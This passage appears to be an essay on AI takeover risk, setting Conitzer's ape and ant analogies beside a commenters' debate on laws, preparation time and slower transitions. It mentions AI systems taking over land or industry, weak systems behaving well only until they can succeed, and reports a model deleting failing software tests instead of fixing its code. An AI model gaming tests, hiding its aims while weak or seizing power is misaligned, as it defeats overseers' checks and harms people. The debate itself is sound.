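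Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. Even a willing and obedient superintelligence could fail people if their instructions did not cover dangers they had never imagined. The mountain gorillas are well guarded but confined to the forest that people left them, rather like the ants in the sixth memoir.

The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic about humans. Conitzer acknowledges that some alignment researchers may have in mind a more modest AI, one that people could still understand with enough effort and help. People could then correct many of the mistakes in the memoirs. For example, they could ask for an antifungal drug once someone explained the disease. Humans would face the ants' problem only if AI systems had options that people could not understand at all.

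### Laws and time to prepare

Unlike apes, people can also make laws before they lose power. They could limit what AI systems may own, require proof that a system is safe before anyone uses it, or give every person a share of the profits.

But laws need someone to enforce them. In African parks, legal protection seems to have done little for apes without guards to enforce it. A law protecting people's land would similarly need enforcers who could stop an AI system from breaking it. If those enforcers were themselves AI systems, people would again depend on whether the systems cared about them or about the law.

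How long people would have to prepare is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports in 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million advanced AI agents at once. These figures don't show how soon AI systems could take over land or industry, but AI is changing much faster than the tools people used against apes did for most of the history the two groups have shared.

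Other comments on *The Problem* discuss whether a slower transition would help. One commenter thinks an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with AI systems roughly as capable as humans before much more capable ones arrived. During those years, people could use the systems for safety research, and everyone would see what was happening.

Another commenter doubts that experience with weaker systems would be enough. He compares the problem to raising a dragon in a city. However much its keepers learn while it is small, they can't be sure how it will behave once it is strong enough to defeat the army, and a single mistake then could be fatal. If 24 things change as the dragon grows up, the keepers might see early signs of 12 and correctly imagine another six, but they would be unprepared for the remaining six.

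His opponent replied that new conditions do not always cause failure. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods would fail, one would have to say how AI systems strong enough to take over are different, and why the difference matters. One possible answer is that a weak system might behave well only because it could not yet succeed at anything else. Tests on weak systems could then mislead people about the strong ones, for which they most need reliable tests.

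The pessimist also doubted that companies would use the extra time well. He pointed out that an AI model was already deleting software tests that its code failed, instead of fixing the code, and that this had not led to a worldwide halt in development. His opponent agreed that a few more years would not remove all the risk, but thought safety methods were fairly likely to keep working if developers kept improving them and increased the systems' abilities slowly.
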